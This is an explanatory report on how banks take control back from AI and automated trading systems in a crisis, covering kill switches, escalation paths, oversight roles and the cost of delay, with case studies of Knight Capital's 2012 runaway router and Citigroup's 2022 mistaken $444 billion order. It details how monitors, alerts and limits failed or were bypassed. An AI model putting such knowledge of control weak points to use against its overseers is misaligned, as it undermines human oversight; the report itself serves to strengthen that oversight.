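# How banks hand control from AI systems back to people in a crisis

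## What human takeover means in a bank

Human takeover happens when people, or simpler tools they directly control, take over work that an AI system was doing. In a bank, that work may be quoting prices, deciding on loans, holding back suspicious payments or, with the newest systems, carrying out a chain of tasks with little supervision. A takeover may be as small as a clerk checking cases that a model would normally clear alone, or as large as shutting down a whole trading operation. Banks plan for it because a system that performs well in ordinary conditions can fail in a crisis, when errors cost more and staff have less time to correct them.

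### AI in banks and the kinds of instability

In 2024, 75% of the financial firms surveyed by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, were using AI, according to the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. In the same survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The two authorities are working on an update, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

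Banks have adopted AI fastest in operations and risk management. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), lists credit risk, document processing, fraud detection and internal controls as typical uses, and finds banks more cautious about core financial decisions. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its advice is not binding. One large international bank in the report looks for new patterns of fraud with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions using other software. The agent proposes detection rules, and human analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. In trading, the FSB found little evidence that generative AI runs anything fully on its own.

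*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) separates three generations of financial automation: software that follows fixed rules, models that learn from data to make predictions, and agents that handle a whole workflow. The distinction matters here because some of the best-documented failures, such as Knight Capital's trading losses of August 2012, involve ordinary trading software. These cases are good evidence of how people stop a machine under pressure, but much weaker evidence of how a learning system goes wrong.

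Instability also takes several forms, which develop at very different speeds. In a fast market shock, prices move sharply within minutes. Exchanges have circuit breakers, which pause trading across a market when prices move too far too fast, but a pause does not repair a faulty system inside one bank. A run on deposits takes hours to days, as large numbers of customers withdraw money because they doubt the bank or expect others to withdraw first. In the data a fraud model uses, a customer legitimately emptying an account can look much like a scam victim. An economic shock works over weeks. Incomes, spending and defaults shift until models fitted to past data give wrong answers, perhaps without a single alarming moment. The FSB adds that firms relying on the same models or data may all act alike and make the stress worse. If that happens, a bank's own system is helping to create the conditions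 that make it unreliable.

### The seven steps

A bank goes through seven steps from the first sign of trouble to the return to normal service. One example is a bank whose model automatically quotes currency prices to clients.

1. Detect. A monitor or a member of staff notices a problem. Banks fix triggers beforehand, conditions such as a loss or error rate that start escalation or takeover. Here the trigger could be a loss of a certain size within five minutes.
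2. Assess. Staff work out whether the fault lies in the model, in its data or in the market. A model can lose money on a bad day while working exactly as its designers intended.
3. Decide. Someone with the right to do so chooses whether to leave the model running, restrain it or stop it.
4. Restrain or stop. The bank cuts the size of trades the model may make, or withdraws its quotes altogether.
5. Fall back. Something else does the work. Dealers might quote prices by hand, or an older pricing formula might take over.
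6. Notify. The bank tells senior managers, affected clients and, where the rules require it, its supervisors.
7. Restart. Engineers find the cause, test the repair and return the model to service, probably with lower limits at first.

The early steps are linked by an escalation path, the set order in which a problem passes from the person or system that detects it to people with more authority, with a time limit at each step. For example, if the head of the currency desk does not answer within three minutes, the question goes to the next person on the list. The FSB recommends that firms set performance thresholds before they see a model's results, where possible, and distinguish acceptable performance from results that need investigation and results that point to a serious fault. A bank can set a different response for each level, such as an assessment for a mild breach and immediate restraints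 on the model for a severe one.

Real cases will not always follow the numbered order. A bank may sensibly restrain first and assess afterwards, and notification often has to begin while the facts are still unclear. Restart can also take far longer than all the earlier steps. The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), issued for consultation, would send a model back through validation and approval after a material change. A repair that takes an afternoon could therefore keep a model out of service for much longer, and the fallback has to last until the model returns.

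### Forms of human oversight

How a takeover begins depends on what role people had before the crisis. With a human in the loop, a person approves every decision the AI makes. The FSB considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives the approval of a health insurance claim as an example. Takeover is then simple in principle, since the person can refuse the AI's recommendation. The weakness is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking about it, which may well lead a reviewer who has accepted a thousand recommendations to accept the next one too.

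A human on the loop steps in periodically or when needed, for instance when the system reports low confidence in its answer. One person can then supervise far more decisions, but can take over only if an alert arrives and there are few enough alerts to read. Both conditions could fail during a run on deposits. A human in command decides how much autonomy a system has and which limits apply to it. The FSB has this role in mind for highly autonomous systems such as agents. The person in command may never see an individual decision and would usually learn of a fault from its results.

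The same list includes the kill switch, although it is a mechanism that can accompany any of these arrangements. It lets a person immediately halt or constrain an automated system. The FSB describes it as ranging from complete shutdown, which firms can use to disable algorithmic trading, to moving work from the machine to people in stages. The list also includes using AI to alert human supervisors, and a right for customers to contest a decision such as a refused loan.

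The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. Human oversight remains one of its 12 voluntary practices, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) set out. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the report recommends more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses. The forms described above come from the June draft.

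### Authority, accountability and the three lines of defence

Authority to intervene is the right to restrain or stop a system without asking anyone first. Accountability is the duty to answer afterwards for what the system did and how people stopped it. Authority and accountability often belong to different people. At three in the morning, a duty manager may be watching the currency model while the executive accountable for it is asleep. If only the executive is allowed to stop the model, the loss grows while someone wakes them. If the duty manager is allowed to stop it but expects to be blamed for every false alarm, the manager is likely to wait for more evidence, and the bank gains little by delegating.

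The FSB addresses both problems by asking that overseers have sufficient "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It suggests that banks reward the quality of oversight decisions and investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends. The Reserve Bank of India asks for staff who understand a model well enough to challenge or override it. It also warns of decision fatigue, which seems a particular danger on the second or third day of a bank run.

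People remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. The FSB's draft leaves accountability with firms and individuals, and the Reserve Bank of India holds a bank accountable for the outcomes of all its models, including those bought from outside suppliers. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested retaining overall accountability is more important than having people approve decisions. This is hard to dispute for very fast systems, since nobody can meaningfully approve decisions that arrive faster than a person can read them. However, accountability has its effect before and after an incident. It may persuade an executive to pay for a good kill switch, but somebody still needs permission to use it during the incident.

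Banks usually divide these duties among three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit that runs the system, such as a trading desk or a lending department. The second is an independent risk function, and the third is internal audit. The Reserve Bank of India applies this scheme to models. The model's owner is the first line, an independent team for validation and model risk management is the second, and audit is the third. Model risk management means a bank's rules for approving, checking, monitoring and retiring its models.

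In a crisis, the business unit normally sees the trouble first and knows the system best. But it loses revenue when the system stops, which is a reason to let the risk function order a stop on its own authority. The drawback is that risk staff may know less about which trades or payments a stop would leave unfinished. Auditors should probably have no part in ordering a stop, because they could hardly judge independently a decision they had helped to make. They can check beforehand that the switch works and examine afterwards how people used it.

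### Why switching off can do harm

A bank can switch off a system without consequences only if nothing depends on it. Otherwise the bank needs a safe state, which is a condition in which the system can be left without the shutdown itself causing harm.

Switching off the currency model stops new trades, but the bank still holds the currencies the model had already bought, and their value keeps moving with the market. If the model also hedged this exposure by making offsetting trades, nobody is now managing the risk. Selling everything at once may be worse, because large sales in a falling market push the price down further. A better safe state might be to cancel unfilled orders, block any trade that adds risk, and let a dealer continue the hedging by hand.

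Human takeover is harder for payments. When a bank turns off a model that screens payments for fraud, it must either let payments through unchecked or hold them. Letting them through exposes customers to theft, while holding them makes wages late and house purchases fail, and during a run could convince customers that the bank has no money left. People also can't review every payment themselves. The bank with the fraud agent in the FSB report processes millions of payments a day, and reviewing just one million at a minute each would take about 2,080 people a full eight-hour shift. Fixed rules would have to clear most payments, perhaps small sums to recipients the customer has paid before, and leave only the largest or most unusual for people.

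Both examples depend on a fallback that does the work once the AI system is restrained or off. The Reserve Bank of India mentions manual intervention, substitution and back-up arrangements, and all of them decay without upkeep. Staff who no longer do a task lose the skill, and DIGIT reports that the FSB's final text lists this deskilling among the risks of AI. Returning to an earlier version of a model is sometimes difficult or impossible, according to the FSB's draft. The draft also describes a bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business, found that it did not consistently beat the existing non-AI model, and kept the older one in use. A bank that retired its old model years ago would have to rebuild one or rely on people.

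### The cost of delay

For a system that loses money steadily, a simple approximation shows what time is worth:

loss ≈ loss rate × (detection time + decision time + action time)

Suppose a faulty trading system loses £200,000 a minute. Staff need 4 minutes to notice the fault, 10 to assess it and decide whether to stop the system, and 1 to carry out the stop. The fault therefore lasts 15 minutes and costs £3 million. Halving the time for assessment and decision would save £1 million, and halving the detection time would save £400,000. A faster kill switch that halved the time needed to carry out the stop would save only £100,000.

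The loss rate may not be constant. If it starts at £200,000 a minute and climbs steadily by £20,000 each minute, the same 15 minutes cost £5.25 million. The shorter decision then saves £2.25 million, because it removes the most expensive minutes.

Limiting the system before staff reach a full decision also helps. Suppose staff in the original example may cut the system's trade sizes as soon as they notice the fault, and that the cut takes one minute and lowers the loss to £40,000 a minute. The first 5 minutes cost £1 million, the 10 minutes of deliberation cost £400,000 and the final minute costs £40,000. The total is £1.44 million, less than half the original loss, even though staff reach their decision no sooner.

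Stopping quickly also has a cost, because some alarms are false. Suppose a needless stop costs £500,000 in lost business. Five more minutes of checking would show whether the fault is real, but would cost £1 million if it is. Stopping at once is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds one in three. A bank can do this calculation in advance and write the answer into its triggers, so the duty manager doesn't have to work it out during the incident.

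The approximation suits a fast market shock best. When an economic shock makes a lending model wrong, the losses come from loans that fail months later, so the bank can't see the loss rate in real time. Detection may take weeks, and deciding minutes faster would make almost no difference.

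## Knight Capital's 45 minutes, August 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a trading system for about 45 minutes, which cost it roughly $460 million. Knight was not a bank and its software was not AI, but its staff had to stop a malfunctioning automated system without a set procedure for escalating the problem. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, set out its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

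### Old code on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100. The router had to count the shares it had bought so that it stopped at 1,000.

Knight used a router function called Power Peg until 2003, then left the unused code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the router's sequence and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. From then on, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

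In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server without it. Knight began installing the code in stages on 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

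### From the first email to the last order

At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, New York time, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The message should have looked odd to anyone who knew that Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts or assigned anyone to act on them, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

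When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems recorded the customers' orders as complete, but the router never received that information. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reported that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to their managers, and the exchange's chief executive said it had contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the exchange's call at about 9:35 and added that Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find which of their systems was at fault.

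Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The trouble had begun on the new code's first day, so the team tried to fix it by removing that code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because customers' orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC did not say when the team removed the code, so how much of the loss this caused is unknown.

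Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first response to most software faults, and Knight's staff were not unusual in making a fault worse by trying to fix it. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 market participants and technology vendors. One trading firm said that its fix for a runaway algorithm had introduced a bug that caused a second runaway algorithm.

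Volume peaked at 9:58, at six times the recent average, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. Accounts of how the trading ended differ. According to the Journal's sources, the exchange called Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second- or third-hand account that draws partly on insiders, reports that somebody flipped a kill switch at 10:15. The SEC's order does not settle how the trading ended.

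In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million completed trades, covering 154 stocks and over 397 million shares. (The SEC (2013) called these 4 million orders in its press release, but counted them as completed trades in its administrative order.) Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

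Knight first put the loss at $440 million. Its third-quarter results raised the figure to $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*), and the figure in the SEC's order is "over $460 million". Spread over 45 minutes, that is about $10 million a minute, but the average is slightly misleading because the loss did not build at a steady rate. During those minutes Knight accumulated unwanted shares and obligations worth about $6.65 billion, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which it could get rid of them. Goldman Sachs agreed to take the shares at a discount. The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 140 stocks it reviewed, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*.

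### Where the seven steps failed

Besides the emails, Knight had a risk-monitoring tool called PMON, and senior staff saw a large position building up on it as the market opened. But PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits for each account, so the person watching had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

The position built up in a holding account with a $2 million limit. At the incident's average pace, the account would have passed that limit in under a second. Even at a hundredth of that pace, it would have taken less than a minute and a half. The limit could have been an excellent trigger, but Knight had not connected it to anything, so the router kept sending orders after the account had passed it.

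Staff spent most of the 45 minutes assessing the problem. The holding account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions had come from. Bloomberg News reported that they looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause. They needed the cause to repair the router, but they could have disconnected it knowing only that it was sending wrong orders.

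Knight had no step for deciding whether to shut the system off. The SEC found that the firm had no supervisory procedures to guide staff when a serious incident developed, and said its technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". Without that guidance, the engineers looked for the bug. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, was at home after a knee operation and learned of the breakdown when a colleague called, he later told Markets Media. His absence might not have mattered if someone in the office had had the authority to intervene.

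Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. According to a footnote in the order, one of its trading groups did have certain strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight had not built a similar stop into the router, perhaps because a router is meant to pass on other people's orders and does not seem to take risks.

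Knight's nearest thing to a fallback was the previous version of its software, which contained the fault. A bank that plans to replace a failing AI model with last year's model could have the same problem if the input data has changed since then. The older model is a safe fallback only if someone has tested it on current data.

At first the exchange notified Knight about Knight's own orders, rather than the reverse. The next day Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had removed the software and that the erroneous orders had not harmed clients. Restarting the business was harder than removing the software. Three large retail brokers, TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, had stopped sending it orders, and only the first two had returned by that Friday. On 6 August a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company.

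### What the market access rule required

The SEC brought its case under rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar venue. Knight had been subject to it since July 2011.

A broker must have a documented system of controls and supervisory procedures reasonably designed to manage the risks of this access. Its financial controls must block orders that would take the firm or a customer past preset credit or capital limits, orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that it complies.

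Much of what the rule requires is automatic. Orders over the limit are supposed to be blocked before they reach the market, without a human decision. PMON could not do this because it showed positions only after the trades had happened. The rule's list of specific controls does not include procedures for handling an incident, but the SEC treated them as part of the general duty to manage risk and found Knight in breach because it lacked adequate ones. The rule also does not explicitly require a kill switch, although European rules on algorithmic trading do.

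Knight reviewed its compliance before the rule took effect and concluded that it passed. The review mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that it complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error.

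Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its desks kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its incident-response procedures. The case was the first the SEC had brought under the rule, which is still in force. The penalty equalled a little over one minute of the trading loss, so the risk of a similar loss is probably a stronger reason to build these controls than the risk of another fine.

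### Would a kill switch have saved the firm?

Several traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that executives normally have a command that halts trading at once, and they could not understand why nobody at Knight had used one. The Chicago Fed listed four controls that might have contained the loss: a kill switch, and limits on how many orders a firm can send in a given time, how large a position it can build up in a day and how much money it can lose. The limits can work even if nobody notices the fault, but a manual kill switch depends on a person who recognises the fault, knows which system to stop and is allowed to stop it.

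Staff and the exchange could see within minutes that something was badly wrong. If Knight had stopped at 9:35, five minutes into the fault, it would have lost about $50 million at the average rate, and probably less, because volume was still climbing. Knight could very likely have survived that. It had reportedly lost $35.4 million in May, when technical errors disrupted Facebook's stock market debut, and had carried on trading.

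Knowing what to stop was harder. A switch for the router alone would have been little use because staff had not yet traced the orders to it. Shutting down the whole firm would have stopped the faulty orders without any diagnosis, but it would also have halted a lot of trading that was working properly, including customers' orders. The router handled only about 1% of US share trading, while Knight as a whole handled about 10%.

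Stopping trading immediately would have made financial sense, even at the risk of a false alarm. Knight's revenue in the previous quarter was $289 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), or roughly $4.6 million per trading day. A needless full-day shutdown would have cost Knight about as much as half a minute of the fault. Stopping immediately was cheaper on average than checking for five more minutes if the chance of a real fault was above about one in twelve. This leaves out customers who might have left after a false alarm, and nobody at Knight knew the loss rate at 9:35. Still, the margin is wide enough to justify a standing instruction to stop first and diagnose afterwards.

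Permission is the least documented condition. The SEC's order does not identify anyone who had the right to disconnect the router, and without incident procedures, an employee who halted a tenth of American share trading would have taken a considerable personal risk. If insiders are right that there was a working switch, the lack of permission may explain the delay better than any lack of technology. Even a prompt stop would have left Knight with the position it had already built up.

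Some circuit breakers tripped that morning, according to WatersTechnology's *Knight Tech Glitch Leads Circuit Breakers to Kick In*, but much of Knight's trading was abnormal in volume and did not move prices far enough to trip them. The Industry Working Group (2012), a committee of exchanges, brokers and investors, proposed that exchanges track each broker's exposure. The exchange would send an alert when a broker reached a set percentage of its limit, and the broker could then explain itself and, if appropriate, raise the limit. If the broker reached the limit, the exchange would cut it off and reconnect it only after an authorised person at the broker confirmed by voice that it was ready. The group also asked exchanges to know whom to call and firms to have a procedure for taking the call.

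At a public SEC roundtable that October, the panellists all favoured kill switches but disagreed on how to build them, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry's trade body. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012) reported that TD Ameritrade's chief technology officer feared an automatic switch might cut off a healthy broker and unsettle the market further, and that in some cases he preferred people to talk first. In Knight's case, the exchange had repeatedly tried talking to people who did not know what was wrong. Another participant said that whether to stop was a commercial decision for each firm. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, disagreed because a runaway system also harms other investors and confidence in the market.

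## Citigroup's mistaken sale, May 2022

On 2 May 2022 a trader in Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order worth $444 billion. Automatic limits stopped most of it, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the rest. A person made the mistake and the trading algorithm did as instructed, so the incident is mainly evidence about limits and alerts. Unlike Knight in 2012, Citigroup was subject to rules that explicitly require a kill switch. Two regulators later published detailed accounts of what Citigroup's staff saw and did.

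### What the rules required

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually known as RTS 6, sets requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept it in domestic law after leaving the European Union. It covers the algorithms and also the systems in which traders enter orders, such as the one where Citigroup's trader made the mistake.

RTS 6 requires "kill functionality", or a kill switch. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which Knight would have struggled to do. The regulation also requires firms to have a way to manage the remaining orders and positions, and to be able to shut down without causing disorderly trading. In effect, firms need a safe state and a fallback, and they must review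 and test these arrangements every year.

Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader must monitor the algorithm in real time. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of the triggering event. The people who receive the alerts must act as soon as possible, but they have no fixed deadline. A firm could meet the five-second standard every time and still take a quarter of an hour to react.

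The regulation is firmer about who must be reachable, requiring that regulators and trading venues have access to the monitoring staff at all times. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill switch or be in constant contact with someone who does. Firms must also periodically test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

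Once a year, each firm assesses itself against the rules. Its risk function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. The firm also runs stress tests at twice the peak number of messages and twice the peak trading volume of the previous six months. The tests cover the kill switch and the monitoring as well as the algorithms. They show whether systems can cope with a very busy day, but not whether they would reject an absurd instruction like Citigroup's mistaken order, which was more than 7,600 times the size the trader intended.

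The Prudential Regulation Authority (2018), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, added its own expectations in its statement SS5/18. It expects firms to have both manual and automatic kill switches, and to require a person to restart trading after either kind has stopped it. Firms must assign an owner to these controls, decide in advance what happens to outstanding orders, and periodically check how quickly the switch takes effect. The written procedure must identify who may restart trading and list what to consider when deciding whether to stop it, but SS5/18 does not explicitly require the names of those who may stop it. The regulator does expect risk managers to have the authority to restrict algorithmic trading, and a named executive to be responsible for the activity under the UK's senior managers regime.

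These requirements appear not to have changed. The UK text of the European Commission's regulation was up to date to 4 June 2026, but the government's legislation website does not show amendments that the two financial regulators make. In October 2026 the National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* described a proposal by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to remove short-selling markers from the regulation's record-keeping rules. The change would not affect the kill switch. In October 2025 every paragraph of SS5/18 still carried its original date of 30 June 2018.

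### How $58 million became $444 billion

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on almost every detail. The trader's desk sold clients products that track shares or indices, and traded the underlying shares to offset the risk. That morning, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked to sell a large quantity of futures on a world share index. The trader planned to begin hedging by selling $58 million of European shares.

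The spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the list of shares was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader entered the trade directly into the order system. The system had separate fields for a sum of money and a number of units of the index, and accepted either. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,684 a unit, the trade came to roughly $446 billion, close to the $444 billion that both regulators give. This created a basket of 349 orders, one for each stock, across 13 countries.

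The trader did check the total, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed for the previous day's closing price. The feed was down, so the system substituted a price of −1, multiplied it by 58 million units, and displayed −58,000,000. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them. An error message would have been much safer, because −58,000,000 looked right to someone who meant to sell $58 million of shares.

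At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Citigroup's system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks, and a single click on "Override soft warnings" dismissed the other 646, which concerned soft blocks. The system did not require the trader to scroll through the list first. The basket's total value was over the soft limit of $100 million, but the warning about it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed only that the system could not find the total.

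A second pop-up, the clearest warning of the morning, then asked for final confirmation and showed a total of about $196 billion, the amount left after the hard blocks. The trader clicked "OK". There is some evidence that Citigroup's traders had learned to ignore such messages, so carelessness may not explain the whole incident. In November 2020 a trader in the same business line closed a pop-up in the same system and sent a basket with the wrong price limits. That trader indicated that the message appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides in the system were appropriate.

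Under RTS 6, when a firm wants to submit an order that its own controls have blocked, the risk function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. Citigroup's trader, however, could override the soft limits alone. The regulators based their findings on other rules, but a second person looking at an order for $196 billion would very probably have stopped it.

### What the automatic limits caught

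The FCA followed the basket through Citigroup's order system and then through its electronic trading system, where the algorithm worked.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created in the order system | 349 | $444 billion | The trader |
| Cancelled by hard blocks on individual stocks | 58 | $248 billion | Automatic |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion | Automatic |
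| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion | Automatic |
| Still free to trade until cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion | The trader |

The first two automatic steps stopped $255 billion, so $189 billion reached the algorithm. Subtracting the suspended orders leaves $26 billion, not $24.6 billion. The $1.4 billion difference equals the amount Citigroup sold, which may explain it, although the notice does not include this explanation.

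Automatic controls therefore stopped about 94% of the basket by value. That figure overstates their effect, because Citigroup could never have sold $444 billion of shares that morning. The trader had chosen an algorithm that splits an order into small pieces and sells them through the day, roughly in line with normal trading volume. If the trader had chosen to sell at once, Citigroup might have sold far more before anyone noticed. The suspensions also came late. By the time the trader cancelled, 283 of the 284 orders that reached the algorithm had sold at least some shares.

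Citigroup's London desk lacked the one control that would certainly have prevented the incident, a hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. Citigroup also had a hard block on any order above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but applied it only to orders that went to exchanges without passing through the algorithms. If the block had covered this basket, it would have cancelled every order in it. The existing hard blocks were too loose, since they allowed orders of up to $2 billion in a single stock.

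Citigroup added both missing blocks on 13 May, 11 days after the incident, and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. These changes would stop another $444 billion basket, whether a person or an AI system had created it. Smaller mistakes could still get through. If a trader typed an extra zero and tried to sell $580 million instead of $58 million, the basket would be far below the $4 billion hard limit and probably below the others. It would set off the soft warning at $100 million, but stopping the sale would again depend on the trader reading that warning.

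Another control had been weakened in an earlier crisis. The trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. The threshold had been 5% since 2015, but staff raised it to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices so volatile. This was sensible at the time, as the old threshold would have interrupted many valid orders, but nobody reviewed the change afterwards. During the mistaken sale in 2022, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and both regulators concluded that a 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within days. A bank that loosens a trigger during a crisis should probably give the change an expiry date, so that somebody has to decide whether to keep it.

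### Who saw the alerts

The sale took place on a British holiday, when many of the European exchanges where Citigroup was trading were open as usual. Citigroup's Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored orders from the bank's own trading desks. It was short of staff, with one post vacant for a year, and its remaining cover was on scheduled leave that day. At 8:48, eight minutes before the orders went out, it handed monitoring over to the electronic execution desk, which usually looked after orders from outside clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspensions on internal ones. The FCA describes the arrangement between the two desks as "a general understanding".

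Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, the monitoring screen received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. Viewers could see that they all came from one desk and one trader. The person covering did not escalate the alerts or the suspensions that followed.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares excluding the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say only that the sales coincided with the drop, and do not attribute all of it to Citigroup. Clients began calling the electronic execution desk to ask what was happening. The desk phoned other parts of the firm and searched the newswires for a cause, although alerts on its own screen could have explained the drop. It learned of Citigroup's part from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the order.

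A second team monitored all of Citigroup's electronic trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its system received 234 alerts about suspended orders and filtered out 226, so the team saw only eight, which left out most of the value involved. The team emailed the electronic execution desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation. It got no reply and followed up four hours later. A proper escalation path would have required a phone call to someone else within minutes.

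At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown that the desk would gain from rising prices on about $1.075 billion of shares. Instead it showed the opposite position, which was worth $800 million, concentrated in Europe and growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, saw the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. Neither regulator explains why the first attempts failed.

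The sales lasted 13 minutes and 50 seconds. For about the first 10 minutes, nobody noticed that Citigroup was responsible, and the trader needed another three and a half to find the error and cancel. If the $800 million on the risk screen consisted only of mistaken sales, Citigroup sold the other $600 million after the trader had seen that something was wrong. The screen may have been lagging, in which case it sold less after that point. Even so, a kill switch that worked at the first attempt could have prevented a good part of the sales.

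Detecting the error sooner would have made the larger difference. If the person covering the alerts had telephoned the trader within two minutes, and the trader had still taken three and a half minutes to cancel, the sales would have stopped at about 9:02. On the same reading of the risk screen, Citigroup would have sold about $430 million of shares by then, less than a third of the actual amount. It eventually lost $48 million on the incident.

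Getting permission to stop trading seems to have been less of an obstacle at Citigroup than at Knight. In May 2021, a faulty Citigroup router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. An IT support team asked the electronic execution desk for approval, cancelled the parent order by hand and had stopped the flow by 2:45, after more than a million orders. The desk had therefore approved a stop before, but in 2022 it missed the alerts and did not connect the falling market with its own firm.

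The 2021 incident arose from a change Citigroup made that January, when it switched off some risk checks in the router because another system already performed them. A software bug disabled three other controls at the same time, including the one that blocked duplicate orders. That control also triggered the alerts, so monitoring staff received none when it failed, and nobody noticed for four months. A bank can avoid this by having a separate system alert staff when a control stops working.

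### The fines and the earlier warnings

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, for a total of £61,646,200. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling early, without which the total would have been about £88.1 million. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. Citigroup's fines were larger than its trading loss, unlike Knight's penalty.

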